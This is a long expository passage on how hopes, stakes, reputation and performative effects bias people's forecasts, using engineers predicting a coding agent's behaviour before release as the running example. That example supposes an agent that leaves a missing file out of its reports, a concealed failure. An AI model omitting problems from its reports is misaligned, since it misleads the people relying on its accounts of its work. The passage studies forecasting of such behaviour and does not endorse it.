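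*The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, reports one finding against the guessing account. The paper describes six further studies, some of them with races between toy cars. As expected, people favoured their own team's car more when the two cars looked evenly matched. Adding obstacles that made the race more random should also have increased the bias, by making any prediction feel more like a guess, but it did not reliably do so. The bias seems to depend more on how evenly matched the options look than on randomness itself.

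For the missing file, this favours asking "What is the probability that the next run will omit it?" over "Will the next run omit it?", especially when the evidence is balanced. Asking for a probability takes no extra effort. But the card experiments give participants the odds, whereas an engineer has to estimate them from logs and test results, and rewording the question can't correct for what she chose to read.

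### Failures to find the effect

Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu have been the most persistent sceptics about wishful thinking. Their paper *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995) reported seven experiments on stated probabilities. In four, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one colour. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two more, people read stories about rivals, such as parents fighting over custody, and making one side more appealing did not make it seem likelier to win. A slight effect appeared only when readers would win a prize if one side won. In the last, people who would profit from a large weekly move in the Dow Jones index thought such a move no more likely than did people who would profit from a small one.

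In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) found that football forecasters gave a team a better chance if they would earn money from its victory. In a follow-up, they drew attention to one team without offering money, and people again thought that team likelier to win. The money may have worked only by making people think about the team, so the first result may not be evidence of wishful thinking.

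Some of these null results are weaker than they look. Readers of the custody story had no real reason to care who won, and participants' comments in the Dow Jones experiment suggested that a prize for accuracy may have suppressed the bias. Krizan and Windschitl's average was almost zero, but the studies behind it differed more than chance would explain, and half the effects pointed towards pessimism.

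Bar-Hillel and Budescu thought that a wish can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people infer from a given body of evidence. An experiment by William Klein (1999) complicates this slightly. People stood to win $15 if one contestant beat another at estimating numbers of dots. Their wish had no effect when they knew nothing about the match, but it did when they had learned who won the first round. Wishes may therefore affect how people interpret evidence, even when everyone has the same evidence.

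### Fear and severe outcomes

People sometimes judge an outcome more likely because it would be terrible. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) found that the severity of an event can raise estimates of its probability. The usual explanation is that someone guarding against a disaster loses more by underestimating the danger than by overestimating it, and so leans towards overestimating. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) studied a related effect in which readers take the same verbal expression of probability to mean a higher number when the event is worse. Readers of a risk report may therefore think a deleted database is more probable than a cluttered message, even if the report calls both "unlikely".

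People can also become pessimistic to brace themselves for bad news. In experiments that Krizan and Windschitl review, students thought they were more likely to test positive for a made-up enzyme deficiency when they believed it was severe, and students short of money were more pessimistic than others about receiving an extra university bill. People also become less optimistic about their own performance as a test approaches, so a forecast made a month before the results may be more optimistic than one made the evening before.

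Extrapolating from students, a safety researcher who studies the harm from concealed failures may estimate the agent's omission rate too high, while a product team that wants to ship may estimate it too low. This extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. A scandal would also hurt the product team, so the team may brace for one. The safety researcher may have warned about omissions for years and want to be proved right, in which case both her hopes and her fears would raise her estimate.

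When deciding what to do, it makes sense to guard against the worse error. A company can believe that omissions will occur in 20% of runs and still prepare for 30%. That margin belongs in the limit the company sets for release. If forecasters have already added a margin to their probability, whoever sets the limit will probably add a second without knowing about the first.

### Whether payment removes the bias

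A football fan who predicts a win for his team may only be showing loyalty, since he loses nothing by being wrong. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) gave fans a reason to be accurate. They asked 770 fans of American football to predict the winner of one game and promised a gift certificate, worth $5 for some and $50 for others, for a correct answer. About half had to predict their favourite team's game, and the rest a game between teams they felt neutral about. The study measured the fans' preferences twice in advance.

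81% of the partisans picked their own team at $5 and 76% did at $50, a difference that could be chance. Some of these fans were right to, because their teams were the favourites. But the odds that fans of the weaker team would pick the stronger one were about a fifth of the odds for neutral fans.

Simmons and Massey then looked only at people who seemed to mean what they said. These 313 "true believers" gave their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, expected to be surprised if it lost, called themselves extremely motivated to be accurate and said they genuinely believed the prediction. They were still biased, but somewhat less so, which suggests that a minority of the other fans had probably backed their team without believing in it.

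Payments did little to reduce the bias in the card experiments either. The pooled odds ratio was 2.09 in studies that paid or urged people to be accurate and 2.31 in those that didn't. Dean Pruitt and Robert Hoge (1965) had people state probabilities for flashes of light. They found a significant bias without a reward for accuracy and no significant bias with one, but the effect only fell from 0.55 to 0.35 standard deviations. A reward gives people a reason to report what they believe and perhaps to think harder, but it can't help someone who has already thought hard about only one side of the evidence.

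### Expecting an AI to choose as oneself would

A forecaster with no hopes may still assume that an AI system will do what she would do. The best test so far is an economics study, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), which recruited 300 Americans online without selecting them for knowledge of AI. Participants first made nine choices for real money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. Then they read the exact instructions given to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot from 2024 that was acting for a human user, and predicted its average choice. A prediction within 10% of that average earned ten cents.

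The researchers had set out their hypotheses beforehand in a public registration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025). For each problem they fitted the line

P = α + ρX,

where X is a participant's own choice and P is her prediction of the model's choice. Everyone was predicting the same average, so if people's own choices played no part in their predictions, ρ would be zero. It was positive in all nine problems, from 0.15 to 0.49, and each estimate was significant at the 1% level. In the sharing problem ρ was 0.35, so a participant who gave away ten tokens more than another expected the model to give away about three and a half more.

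| Problem | Average own choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a stranger some of 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.35 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.37 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens on an even chance of 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.44 |
| Cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.15 |

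As a group, participants also expected the model to behave much like people. On a scale where 0 means the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means it equals the model's, scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

Participants might simply have repeated their own answers from memory. To check, He and colleagues also asked them to predict the model's choice in a problem they had not faced themselves, sharing 200 tokens. Those who had been generous in the other sharing problems expected the model to be more generous in this one too, while their bets were only weakly related to their predictions. People seem to have attributed their own generosity to the model, rather than a particular number they remembered.

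Some of this projection may be reasonable, because a model learns from human writing and someone who knows nothing else about it could treat her own choice as a small sample of what humans do. But a slope of a third or a half gives a lot of weight to a sample of one. When another 300 people predicted other participants' choices, the slopes were about as large, but the average predictions were much more accurate because people resemble one another. Experience with AI tools did not noticeably reduce the projection or make the predictions more accurate. Newer models may behave more as people expect, which would shrink the group's error without stopping individuals from projecting.

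He and colleagues did not ask participants what they wanted the model to do or thought it should do, so the findings are not evidence about hopes or normative judgements. They suggest that an engineer who would always mention a missing file may expect her agent to mention it, while a colleague who writes two-line status reports may expect the agent to leave it out. A panel could measure this effect by asking each forecaster what she would have written herself. The participants had used AI tools at most as customers, so it is unknown whether people who have read thousands of an agent's outputs still project their own habits onto it.

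### What insiders do in other fields

People who know a subject well can still be too optimistic about it. HealthDay reported on a study of American football forecasts that included 32 sports reporters, each assigned to cover one team. The reporters overestimated how many games their team would win, as fans did. The researchers did not choose the reporters' assignments or measure their preferences, so the result could be due to affection for the team or to too much attention to it.

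In *The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight*, Gunther Tichy (2004) compared participants in a large Austrian survey about future technologies by their self-rated expertise and by who employed them. The higher people rated their own expertise, the more optimistic they tended to be about the technology. Tichy attributed this to their involvement in the field and to their underestimating the obstacles between an invention and its use. But people who expect a technology to succeed are also more likely to make a career of it, and the survey can't separate this self-selection from wishful thinking.

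Companies have given their staff money or prizes for accurate forecasts. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, where employees traded contracts that paid out according to results such as sales or project deadlines. At all three firms, the markets forecast more accurately than the company's own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. The clearest flaw was at Google, where prices were too high for outcomes that would be good for the company. Traders with more experience and better records bet against this bias, and it tended to shrink over time. An earlier study of the Google markets, by Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz, found that new employees took the optimistic side of trades and that optimism rose on days when Google's share price rose, but neither study asked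 traders what they hoped for.

The closest match to asking separately what an AI system will do and what it should do comes from research on bargaining. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock had students play the two sides in an injured motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both sides read the same case file. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted what the judge would award, with a small bonus for coming close, and separately said what settlement would be fair. Students playing the plaintiff predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the role must have caused both gaps, including the one in the predictions, even though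 students answered the fairness question separately.

This result also limits what one can conclude from the card experiments. The students were estimating an amount from a messy file rather than picking one of two outcomes, and they were clearly biased even though they were paid for accuracy. Forecasting an omission rate from logs is much more like the students' task than like stating the chance of drawing a marked card.

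In a follow-up, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock and the same colleagues told some pairs which side they were on before they read the file and others only afterwards. Among pairs told beforehand, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with $6,900 and 6% among pairs told afterwards. Most of the bias apparently arose while people were reading. Giving every forecaster the same evidence is therefore not enough to prevent bias if they already know which answer they want. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later found that having each side list the weaknesses of its own case removed most of the gap.

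### From mock plaintiffs to AI developers

An AI developer's employees already know whose model it is when they read the logs. They have also had their role for years rather than an hour, and many of them own shares. These differences suggest a larger bias than the students showed. On the other hand, employees see frequent test results, and the experience at Google suggests that frequent feedback reduces optimism somewhat, at least among people who keep betting. The football reporters, however, were optimistic despite getting results every week. We can only guess how these influences balance out at an AI company until somebody records what its staff hope for alongside what they forecast.

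A bias of a few percentage points would hardly affect an engineer's Brier scores, but it could matter near a decision threshold. If the company would delay the release at a probability of 20%, an engineer who believes the probability is 17% when the evidence supports 20% could change the decision.

Unlike fans and mock plaintiffs, developers can also change the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is right to raise her estimate. Likewise, an engineer who says that omissions will be rare by March may be allowing for her own work to reduce them. She can't justify a higher estimate for release candidate 3 this way, because nobody will change it before the test.

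## How a forecaster's stakes alter what they report

Suppose an engineer believes there is a 20% chance that release candidate 3 will fail its test by leaving out the missing file in at least 40 of 200 runs. If she cared only about her score, she would report 0.2. But she owns shares in the company, wants the model released, and knows that her manager will read the forecast. Her shares could lead her to report 0.27, and her wish for a release could lead her to report 0.15, even though she still believes 0.2. Hope may also have biased her belief, but the methods below deal only with the gap between what she believes and what she reports.

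### A score that works as insurance

Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, showed that the probability an expert reports can depend on what else she stands to gain or lose from the event, as well as on what she believes. They studied scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes (slips that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, which the expert has to price). All three methods produce honest reports if an extra dollar is worth the same to the expert however rich she is, but they can fail if the event affects her wealth and she values an extra dollar less as she gets richer.

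The derivation for a quadratic score is short. Suppose the company turns the Brier score into a payment, so that an engineer who reports r receives k[1 − (1 − r)²] if the model fails and k(1 − r²) if it passes. The scale k is the most she can earn. Raising r slightly brings her more money if the model fails, at a rate of 2k(1 − r), and less if it passes, at a rate of 2kr. Let p be her belief, and let u₁′ and u₀′ be her marginal utilities, the value to her of one more dollar if the model fails and if it passes. She does best where the expected gain from raising r equals the expected loss:

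p(1 − r)u₁′ = (1 − p)r u₀′,

which rearranges to

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × (u₁′/u₀′).

The odds a forecaster reports are the odds she believes, multiplied by the ratio of her marginal utility if the event happens to her marginal utility if it doesn't. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, derive the same condition for every proper scoring rule on a yes-or-no event, so switching to another proper rule would not remove the distortion.

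Suppose the engineer will have $300,000 if the model passes but only $200,000 if it fails, because her shares will fall. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her wealth, a common assumption in economics, then an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her if the model fails. She believes the probability of failure is 0.2, which corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, so she reports a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 0.27.

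This engineer loses money when the model misbehaves, so most people would expect her to play down the risk. She exaggerates it because a higher report pays her more if the model fails, which is when she is poorer. With k at $100, a report of 0.2 earns her $36 if the model fails and $96 if it passes. A report of 0.27 earns her about $47 if it fails and $92.50 if it passes. She gives up roughly $3.50 when the model passes to get $11 more when it fails, like a small insurance policy that costs her 53 cents on average. A consultant who would be hired to clean up after a failure has the opposite incentive. If his ratio is two thirds and he believes the risk is 0.2, he reports 0.14.

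The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that small payments avoid this problem, because people's attitudes to risk matter little when only a few cents are at stake. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, replied that this works only if the rest of the expert's fortune is independent of the event. The scale k does not appear in the final formula, and the ratio of 1.5 comes from the $100,000 in shares, so the engineer's best report is about 0.27 whether the company pays her up to $100 or up to $1. But a smaller payment also gives her less reason to misreport. Even at $100, the insurance is worth about 58 cents to her, so she may well prefer to write down what she thinks.

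Betting can make a forecaster's report entirely independent of her belief. Suppose the company runs an internal market in which a dollar bet on failure brings a profit of $3 if the model fails, and staff can bet either way. The engineer keeps betting until another dollar on failure would no longer benefit her, which happens when 3pu₁′ = (1 − p)u₀′. Substituting this into the formula gives r/(1 − r) = 1/3, so she reports 0.25. A colleague with a different belief would bet a different amount but also report 0.25. Kadane and Winkler likewise got their most extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium.

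### One choice, two possible beliefs

The problem goes beyond attitudes to risk. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and declining an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it would be worth twice as much to her then, the same indifference implies that she gives him only an 82% chance. An observer couldn't tell which belief she holds, even after seeing any number of her bets.

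Most methods for eliciting beliefs assume that money is worth the same to a forecaster whether or not the event happens. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability most economists use, told fellow theorist Robert Aumann that this problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

An engineer at an AI company could resemble the wife in ways that have nothing to do with shares. She may expect to lose her job after a public failure and need the money more, or she may expect to be too miserable to enjoy it. These possibilities change the ratio in opposite directions, and the company wouldn't know which applied even if it knew exactly how many shares she owned.

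### Dice in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested the effect of stakes on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso in 2009. By betting on rolls of two ten-sided dice, the students in effect stated probabilities for 30 events whose true probabilities ranged from 3% to 90%. The experimenters drew one event at random and paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9, under a quadratic scoring rule. In two versions, students also got a bonus if the event happened, 2,000 francs in one and 8,000 in the other.

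A bonus makes people richer when the event happens, so the formula implies that risk-averse students should report lower probabilities. They did so for most events with a probability above 25%, and reports were generally lowest with the larger bonus. But the effect was smaller than the theory implied. The larger bonus should have pushed every report below the true probability, yet students still overstated the chances of unlikely events.

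In two more versions, students could also bet up to 2,000 francs on the event. The theory implied that those who bet part of the money would all report the same number, as in the internal market above. Their reports moved only slightly toward that number.

This is good evidence that stakes alone can alter a report, because the experimenters assigned the bonuses and knew the true probabilities. They didn't ask the students what they hoped for. But the stakes were at most a few times the score, while an engineer's shares may be worth thousands of times any forecasting prize. Armantier and Treich also offered only bonuses, so nobody in their experiment would lose money if the event happened, as the engineer would.

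Results from Google's internal markets suggest that insurance isn't the main motive inside companies. Staff who own shares have a reason to insure themselves by betting on bad news for their employer, since the bet pays when their shares fall. Such betting would have made good outcomes look too unlikely, but Google's prices made them look too likely, so optimism or some other motive must have outweighed any wish for insurance.

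Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, concedes that belief and stakes are hard to separate in theory, but notes that people use scoring rules successfully in weather forecasting, economic forecasting and risk analysis. That record is a fair reason not to dismiss forecasts as worthless. It is less reassuring about a product launch, because meteorologists rarely gain much from particular weather.

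### When the report decides the release

So far, the engineer's report has affected only her reward. Now suppose the company will release the model only if she reports a failure probability of at most 0.15, and will finish and score the test whether or not it releases the model. This example ignores her shares to keep the arithmetic simple.

The forecaster believes the probability is 0.2, so an honest report blocks the release, while a report of 0.15 would allow it. Under a Brier penalty scaled by k, reporting r when she believes p raises her expected penalty by k(r − p)². Reporting 0.15 raises it by k(0.05)², or 0.0025k. If the release is worth G to her, she gains by misreporting whenever G is more than 0.0025k. To remove this incentive, k has to be at least 400 times G.

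If the release is worth $10,000 to her, k would have to be $4 million, and even with an honest report she would be paid $2.4 million less if the model failed than if it passed. Few companies could pay that much. With k at $100, misreporting costs her 25 cents. Including her shares changes little. They make her want to report 0.27, so she would have to lower her report further to reach 0.15, but doing so still costs her only about $1.70.

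A larger score can't entirely remove the incentive to misreport either. If the limit is 0.15, an engineer gains by misreporting whenever her belief exceeds it by less than √(G/k), where G is her gain from reporting within the limit and k is the size of the score. When k is 400 times G, this range is five percentage points wide. If she believes 0.16, she has to move her report by only one point, and k would have to be 10,000 times G to deter her. A safety researcher who wants a delay has a similar incentive. If he believes 0.12, he needs to report only slightly more than 0.15, which lowers his expected score by about 0.0009k.

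Averaging several forecasts helps if only one forecaster has a stake. When ten people believe 0.2, one of them can't bring the average down to 0.15, because even a report of zero leaves it at 0.18. But ten colleagues who all own shares can bring it down to 0.15 by each reporting 0.15, and each faces the same penalty of 0.0025k as before. A developer's staff are much more like the second group, so the usual advice to pool many forecasts helps less with an internal panel than with a mixed one.

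### Choosing forecasters with nothing to gain

The simplest remedy is to ask people who won't be affected by the test result or the decision. Kadane and Winkler call this the no-stakes condition. If it holds, lotteries elicit honest reports even from risk-averse experts, and so do scoring rules when the payments are very small.

Forecasters with no stake in an event often know less about it because, as Armantier and Treich note, they had no reason to learn about it before being asked. They may also acquire a stake later, for example by buying the company's shares after seeing the logs. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a stake too, which could make him lenient or strict, depending on who awards it.

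A company could have insiders supply the evidence and outsiders estimate the probability from it. People with a stake would then no longer make the estimate, but they would still choose which logs the outsiders see unless the outsiders selected the logs themselves.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, sets a looser requirement. An expert's interests do no harm if she would want the same decision as the company whatever probability she held, and they are cheap to offset if they are small compared with what the company has at stake. An engineer with a large shareholding might meet this requirement if the shares would lose more from a bad release than from a delay, but a colleague with a bonus tied to the launch date would not.

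### Paying for the stake

If the company can't avoid the stake, it can try to cancel it. Boutilier's example is a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The local forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor could pay him an ordinary proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision his forecast leads to. The subtraction cancels his gain, so he is left with a proper score and does best by telling the truth. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty the best policy for such an expert has this form.

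The company could pay the engineer $10,000 whenever it doesn't release the model. Release and delay would then be worth the same to her, so even a $100 score would be enough to make truthful reporting her best choice. Removing her interest this way costs far less than outweighing it with the $4 million score. She also doesn't need to know the limit of 0.15, because the company can announce the score and promise to pay her the $10,000 if it decides against release.

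Subtracting $10,000 after a release would have the same effect on her report, but she might refuse to take part. If she expects the company to release the model anyway, she does better by staying out and keeping her full gain. Boutilier shows that a company which can't require forecasts must pay her enough that she does at least as well by taking part as she would by staying out and getting the decision she prefers. The total payment grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, so ten engineers who each want the launch as much as she does would cost the company $100,000 per delay.

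The company must also know what the release is worth to her. Suppose it pays her $10,000 if the release is delayed, but the release is worth $12,000 to her. She still gains $2,000 from a release, and a score would need a scale of $800,000 to stop her from shifting her forecast by five points. If the release is worth $8,000 to her, she gains from a delay and has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Boutilier proves that the incentive to misreport can't exceed twice the width of the range to which the company can narrow each of these values. He also suggests making the score most sensitive near the thresholds where decisions change, since misreporting elsewhere doesn't harm the company.

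His results are mathematical, and he did not test them on people. A company can look up what shares and bonuses are worth, but not what a promotion, pride in the model or dread of a scandal is worth to the engineer. If the company asked her, she would have a reason to name a high figure, because the company would later pay her that amount.

Hiding the limit costs less. Boutilier notes that an expert who doesn't know where the decision changes has less to gain from misreporting, though usually still something. Suppose the engineer thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. Every point she takes off her report then raises the chance of release by five points. If she takes off x, she gains 5xG, where G is what release is worth to her, and loses kx² as a penalty for misreporting, so her best choice is x = 2.5G/k. With k at 400 times G, she would take off about half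 a point, whereas with a known limit she might take off as many as five. With k at only 25 times G, she would take off ten. The limit is also hard to keep secret, because after a few releases staff will have a good idea of which forecasts the company accepts.

A company could instead stop paying for accuracy. In Ouagadougou, students who only imagined the payments gave noisier reports than students who received money, but their reports were closer on average to the true probabilities. Without a score, forecasters have nothing to use as insurance, which removes the incentive to report 0.27. But the incentive to report 0.15 becomes slightly stronger, because misreporting no longer reduces their pay.

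### Lottery tickets and insurance games

Experimenters often pay people in lottery tickets, so that a more accurate forecast gives them a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who follows expected utility theory values a 40% chance of winning exactly twice as much as a 20% chance, however cautious she is about money. Paying in tickets therefore keeps ordinary risk aversion from affecting her forecast, but it doesn't remove the effect of her stakes. If $1,000 is worth 1.5 times as much to the engineer when the model fails, she will still report 0.27. Armantier and Treich point out that the method would work only if her stakes were also in lottery tickets, but salaries are paid in money.

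In Hanson's lottery insurance games, forecasters play an insurance game before anyone has relevant information. At equilibrium, each of them will treat lottery tickets as if the prize were equally valuable in every outcome and as if everyone shared a known prior, the probability people start from before they see evidence. Paying forecasters' scores in tickets can then reveal what each person learns afterwards. Suppose the shared prior for failure is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the engineer then sees a log that is three times as likely if the model will fail as if it won't. She should report odds of 3 to 9, or 0.25, whatever shares she owns.

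The company would learn what her evidence implies, which is often all it needs, but not what she personally believes. However, the game has to come before the forecasters get their evidence, and an engineer who has worked on the model for a year has plenty already. The forecasters also have to update their beliefs perfectly and reach the equilibrium of a game that most of them have never seen. The method seems very unlikely to work in the weeks before a launch.

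### Detecting a misreport

In *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), Tsakas had earlier proposed a simpler test that finds only the direction of a misreport. People earn lottery tickets for their forecasts and then make one extra choice between two coin tosses. The choice involves an action by the experimenter that is sure to raise or lower the event's probability.

For the missing file, the action could be to add a sentence to the system prompt that reminds the agent to report missing files, which makes a pass more likely. The engineer chooses between these options:

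- *Together:* on heads she wins $1,000 and the testers add the reminder, and on tails neither happens.
- *Apart:* on heads she wins $1,000, and on tails the testers add the reminder.

Both options give her an even chance of the money and the model an even chance of the reminder, so her choice can't help the model. It only determines whether she gets the money when the model has better prospects ("together") or worse ones ("apart"). If money is worth more to her when the model fails, she will choose "apart", and by the formula, the same preference makes her overstate the risk of failure. Someone who chooses "together" has understated that risk, and someone who is indifferent has reported her belief. To stop one task from influencing the other, the company carries out only one of them, chosen at random.

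The test adds only one question, but it relies on some strong assumptions. The engineer must have no feelings about the reminder itself, though she might regard it as cheating. The proof also assumes that her report has no effect except to earn her tickets. An engineer who wrote 0.15 to get the model released could still choose "apart" because of her shares, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that she had overstated the risk. The test therefore detects the insurance motive but not the desire to influence the release decision, which probably matters more before a release.

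Tsakas's later method recovers the forecaster's belief by asking about something in which she has no stake. Suppose the testers toss a coin to decide whether to add the reminder, and don't tell the engineer the result. They ask her how likely it is that the reminder was there if the model fails, and how likely if it passes. Once she knows whether the model failed, she has no reason to care about the reminder, so her shares shouldn't affect either answer.

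Suppose she answers 20% and 54.3%. The coin gave the reminder an even chance, so her overall probability of failure, f, must satisfy

0.2f + 0.543(1 − f) = 0.5,

which makes f about 0.125. She thinks that four fifths of the possible failures would come without the reminder, and the model has an even chance of running without it. Her probability of failure without the reminder is therefore 0.8 × 0.125/0.5 = 0.2, the belief that the company wanted to know.

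However, the answers have to be very precise. If she had said 54% to the second question, the calculation would give 0.19, and if she had said 56%, it would give 0.27. A two-point slip in an unfamiliar judgement can therefore produce as large an error as her shares did, and few people can reliably tell a 54% chance from a 56% one. A reminder with a stronger effect would make the method less sensitive to such slips. Both of Tsakas's papers are theoretical and include no human forecasters.

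### What a pessimistic forecast seems to reveal

People may also misreport a forecast because of how it makes them look. Olga Stavrova studied how people judge forecasters in *Social perception of forecasters* (2019). In one of the experiments, as described by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, participants read about Jack, a loyal supporter of a political party. Half learned that he thought his party had a very good chance of winning the next election, and half that he thought its chances were very slim. When Jack was pessimistic, participants doubted his support for the party and loyalty to it.

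Although the participants were judging a fictional forecaster, Jack, rather than making forecasts themselves, their mistake would be easy to make in a meeting about a launch. An engineer who gives the model a 27% chance of failing may seem less committed than a colleague who says 5%, although both may want it to pass. Stating her hopes separately, as the last part of the paired questionnaire allows, may not be enough, since participants doubted Jack even though both versions of his description called him a loyal supporter.

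A small loss of goodwill can shift a report as much as a decision limit can. Suppose the engineer loses goodwill she values at $1 for each percentage point of pessimism in her report. Lowering the report by x then gains her 100x dollars and costs her kx², so her best choice is x = 50/k. Even with k at $1,000, she would lower her report by five percentage points, to 0.15. She would do this only to avoid an awkward conversation, not to influence the release.

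Forecasters may also want to seem confident, which can conflict with seeming loyal. Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) quotes a summary of research by Bagchi and Ince on how consumers judge predictions. A forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning seemed more confident, thorough and trustworthy than one who gave it 30%, apparently because people judge a forecast by the event it names. If this applies to engineers, "an 80% chance of passing" will make a better impression than "a 20% chance of failing", though they mean the same. Forecasters asked for the chance of passing would then have two reasons to give a high number, but those asked for the chance of failing would seem more confident with a high number and more loyal with a low one.

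### Anonymous forecasts inside a company

Anonymity is best at reducing the risk to a forecaster's reputation. If the engineer's manager can't tell which forecast is hers, he can't hold her forecast of 27% against her. For staff who have no influence on the release and don't own many shares, concern for reputation may be the only incentive that needs fixing.

Anonymity leaves the other incentives unchanged. An anonymous engineer who wants the release still gets it if the company acts on her forecast of 0.15. She may even find it easier to misreport, because nobody will remind her of the number after a bad launch. If the company pays her for her score through a third party, she can still use that payment as insurance. Anonymity also doesn't correct a belief already biased by hope.

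Anonymity may not hide who made a forecast in a small team. If five people forecast and the company circulates the average, a manager who knows four of the numbers can work out the fifth. Circulating all five separately can be worse, since a lone 0.4 may identify the one person who has been complaining about omissions for months. Comments also reveal who wrote them, especially when only one forecaster has worked on the relevant part of the system. Staff who suspect they can be identified will forecast as if their names were attached.

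Complete anonymity would also prevent the company from learning whose forecasts to trust. Somebody has to know which answers are whose to score each forecaster over several releases, or to compare what she predicted with what she hoped for and what she owned. An outside auditor could hold the list of names, pay forecasters according to their scores, and give managers only the range of forecasts. The auditor could also report the forecasts of people with shares or launch bonuses separately from everyone else's, as long as each group was large enough that individuals couldn't be identified.

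## Forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

A forecaster can honestly report a correct estimate and still look wrong because other people acted on it before anyone checked it. Most theory on scoring forecasts assumes this cannot happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which supposed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her could influence the event. That is reasonable for forecasts of rain, but an AI developer that receives an unfavourable forecast can retrain the model or cancel its release, and the published forecast may later end up in another model's training data.

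### Warnings that prompt a fix

Suppose the engineer forecasts that the coding agent will leave out the missing file in 20% of runs. Her team then retrains the agent, and the released version leaves it out in 5%. Compared with the released version, her forecast looks four times too high. Her average Brier score is 0.07, while a colleague who said 5% because he had never read the logs gets a better score of 0.0475. If the company used these scores to decide whose forecasts to trust next time, it would wrongly choose the colleague.

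Naming a saved version, as the paired questionnaire does, prevents this mistake. Release candidate 3 stays the same when the team retrains the model, so testers can still check a forecast about it afterwards. Few other fields have this advantage. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking never finds out what would have happened if the patient had continued, whereas a developer can keep the old model and run it alongside the new one.

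Customers care more about the model the company eventually releases. A forecast for that model depends partly on how long the team will work on the problem and whether the fix will succeed. Conditional forecasts separate what the team will do from how the model will behave as a result. The engineer might expect omissions in 20% of runs if the company releases the candidate unchanged and in 6% if it first retrains for two weeks. If she thinks retraining is 70% likely, her overall forecast is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 10%. Someone who heard only the 10% wouldn't learn that two weeks of retraining could remove most of the omissions.

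### When a wrong forecast scores best

A forecaster who anticipates the team's reaction may do better by misreporting, even if she cares only about her score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study an expert whose report r changes the probability of the event to f(r). They treat a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that f(r) = r, so it still matches what she believes after everyone has heard it.

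Suppose the agent would have a 30% chance of failing its test if the engineer reported no risk, and each percentage point of risk she reports prompts enough extra work to lower that chance by half a point. Then

f(r) = 0.3 − 0.5r,

and the honest report is 0.2, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she reports 0.275 instead, the team works harder, the risk falls to about 0.16 and her expected penalty falls to 0.149. Her forecast is now less accurate, but failure has become rarer, and a rarer event is easier to score well on.

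With the Brier score, the best report satisfies

r − f(r) = s(r − ½),

where s is the change in the event's probability for each unit of change in the report, as long as the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. Here s is −0.5. The error disappears if the forecast has no influence, and for a given influence it grows as the report moves away from one half. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a report other than the only honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions, an honest report is almost never the best-scoring one.

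The engineer's exaggeration at least makes the agent safer. In another of their examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if they expect one. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, because each would bring about the probability it states. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a newspaper that cared only about its score would have no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run much less likely.

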